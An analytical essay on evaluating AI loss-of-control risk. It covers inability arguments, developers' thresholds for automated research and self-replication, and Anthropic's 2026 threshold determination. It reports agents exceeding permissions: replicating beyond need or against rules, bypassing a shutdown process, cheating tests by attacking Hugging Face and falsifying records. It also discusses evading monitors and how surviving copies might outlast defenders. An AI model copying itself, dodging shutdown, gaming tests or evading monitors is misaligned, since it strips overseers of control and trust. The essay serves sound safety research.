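Written out in full, an inability argument has five premises:

1. The harm requires a certain ability.
2. A model with that ability would pass a certain test.
3. The model fails the test by a clear margin.
4. The evaluators got close to the model's best performance.
5. The margin will last until the next test.

If all five premises are true, the model can't cause the harm before evaluators test again. But a developer can rarely be certain of any of them. If each premise has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all five are true could be as low as 50%, or about 59% (0.9^5) if the doubts are independent. To be 90% sure of the whole argument, the developer needs to be about 98% sure of each premise. If a premise is false, the model may still lack the ability to cause the harm, but the tests haven't shown that it does.

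Anthropic's February 2026 case for Claude Opus 4.6 assumed that the harm requires full automation of research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* disputes that assumption. Progress might speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, even if people still chose the direction of the research. A threshold set at full automation would miss that acceleration. The same problem arises for replication if a developer treats stealing the weights as essential even for open models.

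A failed test rules out an ability only if the ability requires everything the test requires. An agent that can't pass a cloud provider's identity check fails that part of RepliBench, but it might still be able to copy itself onto computers it has broken into. Easier tasks, like those Kinniment and colleagues chose in 2023, reduce this problem, but models pass them sooner.

A model with a very low success rate may still be close to a safety threshold. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, GPT-5.1 made no working copy in the 85 runs in which it did not refuse. By the formula for zero successes, its true success rate under those conditions was probably below about 3.5%. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released four months later, succeeded in 33% of such runs. Replication takes several steps in a row, so a model can improve at most of them while its overall score stays at zero.

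Using benchmark scores to set safety thresholds assumes that the evaluators got close to the model's best performance. This can be false if they elicit the model's abilities poorly or the model deliberately underperforms, and a developer that tests the model only with its own scaffold may not notice.

**The margin will last.** Suppose that the threshold lies at k times a model's present level on some measure, and that the best models double their level every D months. Then:

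time until the threshold = D × log₂(k)

If the threshold is four times the present level and that level doubles every four months, models will reach the threshold in eight months. If the threshold is only 1.5 times the present level, they will reach it in about ten weeks. A developer that overestimates the doubling time by a factor of two will think it has twice as long as it does. Google DeepMind tried to address this in its first safety framework, from May 2024, by aiming to retest its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power (which also counts better algorithms) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

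Fixed intervals work less well when progress speeds up. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described its models as of 15 July. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

### Where the companies draw the line on AI research

The table compares the safety thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026).

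| Developer | Threshold for AI research | Place of replication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High": AI helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical": AI is a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps this up for months | A research category, with no threshold |
| Google DeepMind | AI substantially speeds up AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate, or can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI at a similar cost | No threshold |
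| Anthropic | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation | No threshold |

All three companies' thresholds describe an effect on research, which no benchmark measures directly. OpenAI runs MLE-Bench Revised as one of its tests for self-improvement, and Google DeepMind used RE-Bench when it tested its Gemini 2.5 models. A low score on such a test is decent evidence that an agent can't replace a research team, but a high score doesn't show how much the agent speeds up researchers' work.

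Anthropic and OpenAI also set their thresholds at different levels. If AI doubled a company's rate of progress, the company would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's definition of "Critical".

Anthropic counts the pace of progress as doubled when one year brings as much improvement as two normal years. In its example, computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement overall. The pace has doubled if a single year brings an 81-fold (9 × 9) improvement. Anthropic stresses that this is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity.

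To meet Anthropic's threshold, the pace of progress must be double both the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, as opposed to new staff or more chips, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

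Anthropic's earlier thresholds were easier to reach in some respects. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the older wording, under which a model qualified if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. A model could also qualify by causing a dramatic acceleration, defined as two years of progress in one year, measured against the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024. Changing the standard from one entry-level researcher to the entire research staff made it much harder to meet. There is a case for the new threshold, since replacing one junior employee would not by itself cause an intelligence explosion. But a company that raises a threshold as its models approach it also gives itself more time before it has to act.

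Anthropic's 2026 policy contains no pass mark for any test. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and asks developers to make a strong argument for safety instead. This leaves room to use better evidence as it appears, but Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of what counts as a good argument.

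### How replication lost its threshold

Air and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI reduced the role of replication in their frameworks. Anthropic first made it a trigger for ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, which are sets of increasingly strict safeguards. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, made replication a checkpoint that did not require ASL-3, and version 3.0, in February 2026, left it out of the thresholds. OpenAI moved replication from a tracked category to a research category, so it no longer affects whether a model can be released.

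Under Anthropic's original policy of September 2023, a model showed early signs of self-replication if its overall success rate on a list of tasks reached 50%. The 2024 version set a checkpoint, and a model that reached it would get further evaluation while the company prepared stronger safeguards. The current policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned systems with extensive access to sensitive assets, and one for automated research.

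OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked "model autonomy", which combined replication with self-improvement and other abilities. The 2025 version kept self-improvement as its own tracked category and moved autonomous replication to the research list, so replication had never had its own tracked category. Google DeepMind similarly had a threshold in 2024 for models that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of themselves on rented hardware, but dropped it from the February 2025 version of its framework.

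Anthropic explained its change by saying that replication, at the level it had specified, did not require ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI reserves its tracked categories for risks that meet several criteria, including that the harm is plausible, severe and measurable, and puts risks that don't yet meet them in the research list. These reasons have some merit, since a model that can copy itself to a server when told to may do little harm there, depending on its other abilities. Anthropic's change also made less practical difference than it might seem, because the company now maintains ASL-3 protections to guard against biological and chemical weapons.

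However, the reasons date from when models were bad at replication. Palisade's experiments have since shown that some models can install working copies on easy targets. This weakens the claim that the ability is too remote to need a threshold, though it doesn't prove that the original thresholds should return. If a company found that its model replicates reliably, these thresholds would not require it to add a safeguard for that reason alone.

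The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories must always assess their most advanced models for four risks, one of which is loss of control, including through self-replication.

The code requires each developer to define measurable levels of risk in terms of what its models can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached. The developer must then decide which levels are acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in its tests, such as weak elicitation. It must reduce any unacceptable risk before going ahead. These duties correspond closely to the premises about elicitation and margins. But because the code does not set a level of ability that counts as too dangerous, two companies could comply with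 it and still set very different thresholds for replication.

### When models pass the tests

Once a model saturates a test, the developer can no longer cite failure on that test as evidence that the model is below a safety threshold. The developer can then build a harder test, which takes time and may also saturate, or look for another kind of evidence. For Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

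The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR objected that this could mean anything from 0% to 50%. The results would have been the same whether all 16 employees thought the chance was 1% or 40%.

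Five of the 16 participants first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the correct result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing. METR published two versions of its review, one based on the report as it first received it and one that allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. In the first version, METR treated the miscount as a significant problem.

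The follow-up could have biased the result toward lower risk, because Anthropic contacted only employees whose answers implied a higher risk. METR had no reason to think that anyone had put strong pressure on these employees, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. The survey's wording may also have affected the answers. ASL-4 was in the title, employees read in the first line that their answers would help rule that level in or out, and the main table was about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

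METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but for different reasons. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Evidence from public use helps in judging a model that is already out, but the decision to release one has to rest on other evidence, such as METR's tests, as long as they haven't saturated.

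METR reviewed only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so its agreement did not extend to Claude Mythos Preview. METR also questioned Anthropic's assumption that AI research gives an early warning for other fields. It thought the assumption was probably true but wanted an explicit argument for it, such as a comparison of how models perform against experts in each field.

For later surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%. It also suggested measures that might reveal an acceleration sooner, such as the efficiency of algorithms over time and spending on different parts of the research. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but removed nothing from it.

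Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated by August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's document. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, and now relied more on how fast its models were improving. thezvi reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI still reported results from MLE-Bench Revised in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that month.

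A benchmark can saturate while models are still far from automating research, and it then can't measure how far they have left to go. The pace of progress doesn't have this problem and is much closer to what Anthropic's threshold describes, but a developer can measure it only after several models have appeared. An estimate of "at least 1.5" also doesn't show that the true value is below 2, because it has no upper limit.

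### Had Anthropic crossed its own line?

METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. METR derived a factor of 1.97 from the private risk report. In Anthropic's example of ninefold annual progress, that factor corresponds to about a 76-fold improvement in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. No existing method can measure a difference that small. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

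After METR published its study of Anthropic on 5 November, Cotra compared the findings with the company's policy. Thezvi quotes her as writing that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compares successive versions of the filing with the company's other statements:

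| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic stated |
|---|---|
| August | Progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had missed an acceleration in this way before, and might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though this was uncertain |
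| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

Until 10 November, Anthropic also stated in the filing that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. It removed that sentence when it announced the new determination.

Zinner points out that the last two statements are compatible, because the system card covers one model while the determination concerns the company's research as a whole. The policy also allows for both, since Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" a doubled pace. Anthropic and Cotra reached the same conclusion on different grounds. Cotra judged that the acceleration had already happened, whereas Anthropic relied on what it expected to happen and said explicitly that its decision did not rest on what it had observed from current models. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic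 also wrote that the model did not seem close to replacing all of its researchers and engineers, so only the pace of progress met the threshold.

The observed pace is disputed. Like dprkay, the philosopher Toby Ord attributes part of the apparent acceleration to a one-off jump with Mythos. Rodriguez reports that, after allowing for the jump, Ord finds Anthropic's progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before, well short of the threshold. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other parts of its analysis, which Anthropic redacted, leaving only the test scores.

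Even if Ord is right about the past, Anthropic could still be right to expect a doubled pace. The case for waiting for scores to confirm this is weak, because by the time they show a faster trend, the research behind them is finished and the company may already be using the new models to build their successors. Acting on a forecast avoids this delay but makes the decision harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, or how much acceleration it expects from them and when. METR saw forecasts for a future model during its study, but Anthropic did not allow it to publish them.

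A company's incentives could also bias its forecasts about itself in either direction. A company about to sell shares has an incentive to warn investors of every risk, since it may be liable for leaving one out. It might also benefit if investors believe that its research is speeding up. Both motives are reasons to want the forecasts made public, though neither shows that Anthropic's determination was wrong.

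### What crossing the line requires

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic treated a threshold as a condition for going ahead and described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

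At the threshold for automated research, the industry recommendations differ greatly from Anthropic's own plan. The recommendations call for a strong argument that no user, thief or employee could use the models to cause a catastrophe, even with a powerful state's support, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one. Anthropic expects this to require roughly "Security Level 4", a standard from the research organisation RAND for defence against very capable attackers. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, systematically test its models' alignment, and publish risk reports with outside review. It also plans to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do so.

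Anthropic says it made the change because a pause by one company could make things worse. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped METR develop the original idea in 2023, defends the rewrite on the grounds that such policies should remain works in progress.

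Critics accept that commitments may need exceptions but object to how Anthropic presented its earlier commitments. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had never described the policy in private as conditional on what other companies did. If a company sets its own threshold and can weaken the consequences of crossing it as its models get close, outsiders have less reason to rely on that threshold.

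Some of the planned measures were in place before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the company's goal for finding ways around its safeguards as completed on 6 October, almost three months early. To do this, Anthropic built an automated system and compared its results with those of its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses. The goal covered only the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and the comparison used only the biological ones, so meeting the goal provides little evidence about risks from automated research.

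In the 10 November filing, Anthropic wrote only that it was "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the company had already told investors that it did not expect to be able to let Claude design and build new frontier models entirely by itself without meaningful human oversight. It was also considering changing its policy to preserve human control over the development of such models.

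Anthropic gave a fuller response on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic had also delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had also begun to assess, before using major new algorithms in training, whether they would make its models harder to monitor.

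Amodei recommended a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days in the same post. The difference matters most if the feedback loop speeds up. If each new model has to wait w days before it can help build the next, there can be at most 365/w generations in a year, however fast the research becomes. A 14-day wait allows up to 26, which hardly limits a company that now produces a new model every month or two, while a wait of 60 to 90 days allows at most four to six.

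Either limit applies only to the number of generations, so each generation could still be a bigger step than the last. A 14-day wait also gives people little time to test a model before it starts work on its successor. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time. According to Mathur, he also called for legislation that would limit recursive self-improvement at every company and let regulators block the training or internal use of models whose risks they consider unacceptable. Under such a law, a company would no longer decide alone whether it had crossed a threshold and what to do next.

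## What must hold besides capability for control to be lost

An AI system that passes every replication and engineering test might still never try to escape or never have the opportunity, and if it did try, people might stop it. The evidence on these points is thinner than the evidence on capability, and much of it comes from simulations, whose results depend heavily on what the researchers asked the agent to do and which alternatives they left open.

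### Whether a system would try

A system with no wish to survive may still copy itself if copying is a useful step towards its goal. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would take this step without being told to. It covered 18 models in 21 versions, as three models were tested both with and without extended reasoning. Each agent ran an online service on a cluster of machines and could start more copies of itself there. The load on the service then rose until responses became too slow, and the agent had to restore the service to a healthy state.

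Zhang and colleagues report that over half of the models showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication, meaning that an agent made more copies of itself than the task required. In ten trials each, 18 of the 21 versions copied themselves at least once, and 14 made too many copies at least once. The instructions did not mention copying, but it was part of the agent's job. Sharing the work among more copies is a standard way to fix an overloaded service, and the researchers counted the task as complete only if the agent had at least three copies running.

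The number of copies an agent made is more informative than whether it replicated at all. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 both replicated in all ten trials, but Claude made two copies each time, while Qwen averaged between six and seven and always made too many. Qwen's excess copies could reflect poor judgement about the load rather than a tendency to spread. When Qwen3-8B used extended reasoning, it sometimes checked whether its first new copy was working before adding more, and it made too many copies in five trials, compared with seven without extended reasoning.

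The researchers then forbade four of the versions to use any of the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, and OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in two of ten trials, down from nine. Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning still copied itself in nine. The paper describes the Claude models as fully compliant, but its results show Claude Sonnet 4 copying itself in all ten trials. Copying under this restriction is better evidence of a harmful propensity because it broke a rule, although the agents had also been told to fix the service and had no obvious permitted way to do so.

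Finally, the researchers warned agents that they would be shut down and replaced if they failed. o4-mini copied itself in three of ten trials instead of two, and the other three versions did so as often as before. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that pressure to survive can override restrictions, but a difference of one trial could easily be chance.

In a second scenario, which threatened the service more directly, an automated process kept shutting down the agent's copies to free up resources. The only lasting solution was to set up a separate service that the process did not touch. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents this termination-threat scenario as new, but it comes from the same Shanghai laboratory as Zhang and colleagues' work and reports the same results, so it isn't independent confirmation. The report dates from February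 2026, but the models in this test date from mid-2025 or earlier.

Of the 21 versions, 18 copied themselves at least once, but only seven ever set up a separate service. The others that copied themselves kept adding copies to the service under attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning moved most often, in seven of ten trials. Liu and colleagues were most alarmed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which made 90 copies over ten trials but moved successfully in only two.

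The researchers had told each agent that its "primary mission" was to keep the service continuously available, and they counted the move as completing the task. A human engineer with the same orders might well have done the same, but the agents also knew that the shutdowns were meant to free up scarce resources, and none of them had permission to bypass them. The scenario shows that some agents will evade a shutdown process if their instructions make staying in operation the goal, but not that they would adopt this goal themselves. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), an earlier version of the report, treats an agent's own decision to replicate as the direct source of the risk, but in both scenarios that decision followed closely from the assignment.

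*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) made the wrong choice much clearer. In each of 979 simulated scenarios, an agent has a permitted tool and a forbidden one. The researchers tell it that either tool would complete the task and warn it of the harm the forbidden one would do. The permitted tool then returns an error every time, and the agent learns that the fault lies elsewhere in the system. A series of messages puts increasing pressure on it to finish, for example by citing a deadline, a shortage of resources or a threat to the agent itself. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or the messages run out.

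Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% on the benchmark's measure of how readily a model chooses the forbidden tool. o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the researchers gave that tool a harmless-sounding name, although the tool's function and the warnings stayed the same. Much of o4-mini's caution seems to have depended on alarming words in the name.

An agent in PropensityBench can always decline to break the rule, but then it fails its task, because the researchers have blocked the permitted method. The test measures how firmly a model keeps to a rule under pressure, and it probably overstates how often the model would break the rule if the permitted method worked. Repeated pressure can also turn a weak tendency into a high score. An agent with a 5% chance of giving in to each of twelve messages would give in at some point 46% of the time. The overall scores cover hacking,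 biology and chemistry as well as self-proliferation, and only 26 of the 979 scenarios are about an agent making a complete copy of itself.

None of these experiments found a model replicating when its task gave it no reason to, and the AI Security Institute has reported no evidence of that either. This is only partly reassuring, because people give real agents goals such as keeping a service running, and some of the agents' tasks turn out to be impossible. Zhang and colleagues mention a case outside the laboratory in which a misconfigured agent kept adding copies on a user's cluster without limit.

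### Whether it would have the opportunity

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were among tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched in a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models ran with reduced safeguards. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat, whereas Fortune (2026) had earlier reported, in July, that they were looking for answers to the test. METR's report also quotes one agent that considered the attack malicious and refused to join. The activity died down after many of the agents' runs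 ended on 12 July.

The incident is strong evidence that agents can act far beyond what they are permitted to do without anyone asking them to. They attacked a real company, and METR found that agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned task. Capability, propensity and opportunity were all present outside a simulation.

This case is much weaker evidence about replication. OpenAI had started all of the agents itself, so the 1,200 that found the message board were not produced by self-copying. METR's main findings include no case of an agent copying its own weights or setting itself up to keep running on outside machines. The agents' known aim was to pass a test, which did not require them to keep running afterward.

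The incident also shows how opportunities can spread. A single agent set up the main message board, and more than 50 others were using it within a few hours. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of its environment, and a developer runs 10,000 agents independently, the chance that at least one finds a way out is about 63%. If that agent can tell the rest, they no longer have to find it themselves, so testing agents one at a time could badly underestimate what a large group would do.

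Developers have more control over opportunity than over propensity, since they decide which networks, accounts and files an agent can reach. But this control is unreliable. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments, and that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent such escapes.

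An agent with an opportunity to break out may still have no opportunity to replicate. An agent normally uses a closed model by sending requests to the developer's servers, so it may have access to the internet but not to its own weights. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the "copies" of closed models consisted only of the agent's software and settings and still sent requests to the developer. An agent that runs on an open model can download its weights, but it still needs a machine that can run them.

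### Whether people could stop it

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's infrastructure, so OpenAI could have stopped them if it had recognised the danger in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their testing environments. According to CyberInsider, OpenAI later found that its current monitoring of the models' reasoning would probably have detected the activity more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had not applied its strongest safeguards in the test.

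OpenAI now requires staff to halt a run after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This rule might have stopped the attack. METR doesn't know why so many runs ended on 12 July, so their ending isn't evidence that people had stopped the attack.

Stopping copies on other people's machines is harder, and there are good arguments on both sides about whether it would work. Those who expect copies to be found can point out that the most capable models need expensive chips, whose owners have good reason to check what is running on them. A cloud provider can close an account, and the owner of a hacked server can disconnect it. If the copies still depend on a closed model, its developer can stop them all at once by refusing their requests. Copies of one system also tend to resemble each other, so the signs that reveal one can help defenders find the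 others.

The opposite case rests on small copies. A model that runs on household devices doesn't need a data centre, and the owner of a television box may never look at what it is doing. Defenders also have to find nearly all of the copies, while the population needs only a few survivors. Suppose that there are 1,000 copies and that defenders have a 99% chance of finding each one within a month. About ten would remain. If the chances were independent, the chance of finding all 1,000 would be:

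0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

If the ten surviving copies then doubled every four and a half days, there would be about 1,000 again a month later. Shutting down a running copy also doesn't delete weights stored elsewhere. Someone who had saved the weights could start it again, and an open model's weights are already public.

These numbers are made up, and they favour the copies by assuming that vulnerable devices never run out and that defenders have to find each copy separately. If all the copies got in through the same weakness, a manufacturer might be able to close it on every device with one update. The defenders' chances of removing each copy would then be far from independent, and the defenders could well remove the whole population. However, owners of cheap devices often don't install updates, and some manufacturers never provide any.

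The harm from missing a few copies would depend on what they could do. Zhou and Freeman's experiments on television boxes suggest that, with today's models, the copies that would be easiest to hide are also the weakest. A powerful copy needs hardware that draws attention. If nobody could find and remove a few slow copies, they might meet the definition of loss of control but do no more harm than the self-copying malware that people have dealt with for decades. Defenders would lose some of this advantage if small models became much more capable, or if someone with a data centre deliberately protected a large model.

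### Combining the factors into one score

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, proposed a way to combine capability with other conditions. They give each model a score from 0 to 1 on three factors and multiply the results:

loss-of-control score = M × C × E

M is misaligned motive (pursuing goals that people did not intend), C is the capability to cause harm, and E is the ability to escape detection by a monitor. The researchers divide these factors into 13 aspects, such as self-preservation, cyber capability and deception, and measure them with 29 kinds of task. Each factor's score is the average of its aspects' scores. The 13 models they tested, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had overall scores between 0.06 and 0.17.

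To test whether the scores predict failures, the researchers built 20 simulated scenarios with 20 variations each. A run counted as a failure if the agent achieved a harmful objective and a monitor, the older model GPT-4.1, did not notice. For each scenario, they calculated a separate score from one relevant aspect of each factor. Higher scores tended to go with higher failure rates, with a correlation of 0.57 across all pairs of models and scenarios. The scores therefore account for about a third of the variation in failure rates (0.57² ≈ 0.32).

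When the researchers averaged each model's failures over all the scenarios, the correlation was 0.84. Averaging removes much of the variation between scenarios, so the score is better for ranking models than for predicting what a given model will do in a given situation. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.84 correlation runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. The real uncertainty is larger because five of the models belong to the same Qwen family.

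Both figures concern simulations that resemble the tests behind the score. Some of the scenarios also push the agent towards the harmful act. In one, its instructions include keeping a hidden copy of malicious code that it is supposed to destroy. Failures in these scenarios partly reflect obedience to bad instructions. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have validated the score only in simulations, since nobody can safely observe a real loss of control.

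Multiplication makes every factor necessary, so one factor near zero keeps the whole product low. The numbers in this example are made up:

| Model | Motive | Capability | Evasion | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| A, slightly better at evasion | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.041 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.027 |

Model A has a far worse motive and far greater capability than model B, but a lower product, because monitors nearly always catch it. Perfect capability would raise its product only from 0.008 to 0.009, while a small improvement in evasion, from 0.01 to 0.05, would make the product five times as large and put A above B. A safety case for model A would therefore depend almost entirely on whether evaluators can tell 0.01 from 0.05. Such small values are hard to measure, especially if the model might hide its ability to evade monitors.

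Developers can also choose which of these conditions to target. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to correct its worst motives, and its failure rate in the simulations fell from 32% to 25%. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect from the model lowered the rate only to 30%, and combining the two measures lowered it to 22%. The training barely affected the model's general abilities, whereas reducing its capability to do harm would probably have made it less useful.

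The factors are not always necessary, however. An agent doesn't need to be good at evasion if nobody is watching, and a person who deliberately releases a system can supply the motive. The formula also has no separate term for opportunity, so a model receives the same overall score whether it runs in a sealed environment or has access to a company's whole network.

Within each factor, the researchers average the aspects instead of multiplying them, so a high score on one aspect can make up for a low score on another. Self-replication is one of two kinds of task in one of the three aspects of capability, which gives it a weight of one-sixth. If a model with scores of M = 0.4, C = 0.5 and E = 0.4 went from complete failure to complete success at replication, C would rise to about 0.67 and the overall score from 0.08 to 0.107. Yet if a route to loss of control requires replication, that change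 could make the route possible. The motive score has a similar weakness, because many models scored highest on flattery and on favouring AI over people, neither of which implies that a model would try to escape.

The product is a score, not a probability, so 0.17 does not mean a 17% chance of losing control. Even if the three factors were probabilities, multiplying them would assume that they are independent, as it does for the steps of replication. Suppose that a model has a harmful motive in 10% of situations, the capability to act on it in 10%, and a way past the monitor in 10%. If these are independent, all three occur together in 0.1% of situations. If they always occur in the same situations, the figure is 10%. If any two of them never occur together, it is zero.

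There are reasons to expect some of these factors to coincide. In tests by Huang and colleagues, extended reasoning raised the Qwen models' misaligned-motive scores by 18% to 33% and generally made the models more capable too. A situation can also affect several factors at once. In the Hugging Face incident, impossible tasks gave agents a reason to cheat, and the agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions because they expected someone to check how they had solved the tasks.

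More capable models are not always more evasive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was good at recognising that it was being monitored but much less willing than Gemini 3 Pro to act against the monitor. Huang and colleagues suggest that alignment training may explain such differences, but they do not establish how the factors interact. Evaluators would have to measure how often a motive, the capability to act on it and a way past the monitor occur in the same run. Testing each factor separately cannot show this.
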